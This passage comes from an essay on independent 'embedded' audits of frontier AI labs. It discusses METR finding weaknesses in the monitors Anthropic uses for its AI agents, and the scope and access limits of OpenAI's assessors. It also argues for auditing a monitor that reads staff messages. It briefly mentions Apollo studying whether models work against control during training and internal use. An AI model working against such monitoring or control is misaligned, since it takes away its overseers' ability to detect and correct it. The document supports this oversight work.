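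Outside assessors have the technical skill to test a monitor. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab, meaning one in which outsiders have access to the lab's internal systems, staff and documents. The result is good evidence that a small outside team can find faults in a monitor, although the systems tested watch AI agents, not staff.

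Both labs expanded such work in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which has six members according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That aim could cover a staff monitor, but it isn't a promise to open one to inspection.

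OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Their announced subjects, partly from the company's text as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concern AI models:

| Assessor | Announced subject | Could it cover a staff monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against control in training, tests and internal use | Possibly, if an OpenAI model runs the monitor |
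| METR | Misbehaviour in a large training run, and a later test of monitors | Only if OpenAI includes it |
| Transluce | Tests of models' alignment after training | Not on the present terms |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Not on the present terms |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest, because a model that reads staff messages is used internally. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study several stages of development, so they would have to divide their time between a staff monitor and their other work.

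The access rules would also make such an audit difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. That protects staff privacy, but an auditor needs to see a conversation to tell whether the monitor misread it. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which may deter employees who think the company is misusing its monitor.

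Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say publicly when OpenAI refuses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

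OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some caution is reasonable, because every extra person who can read staff messages could leak them. The practical remedy would be to let assessors see the messages behind a random sample of alerts, with the employees' consent where possible, rather than all of Slack.

Even auditors with wider access could not publish everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. An audit of a staff monitor would contain personal details as well as trade secrets, so outsiders would probably see even less. They could still see the number of overseers flagged, the number expected and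 the results of the paired tests.

Money can compromise an auditor too. Martin and Mercer compare company-funded research on AI safety to the tobacco industry's research on smoking. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, apart from computing, equipment and workspace. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors disclose conflicts of interest and keep editorial control. They also suggest a waiting period before assessors can join a lab they have assessed.

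An existing assessment could cover the staff monitor without a new institution. Charnock and colleagues propose extending embedded assessments to the security measures that protect model weights, and reporting serious unresolved findings to the board. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's safety rules. Those rules concern catastrophic risk, so the auditor might never look at a staff monitor unless the lab's published safety framework relies on one.

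Embedded assessors are also insiders, and Charnock and colleagues list activity logging and anomaly detection among the ways to stop them misusing their access. A lab should do this with software separate from its staff monitor, because otherwise the monitor could raise alerts about the people auditing it.
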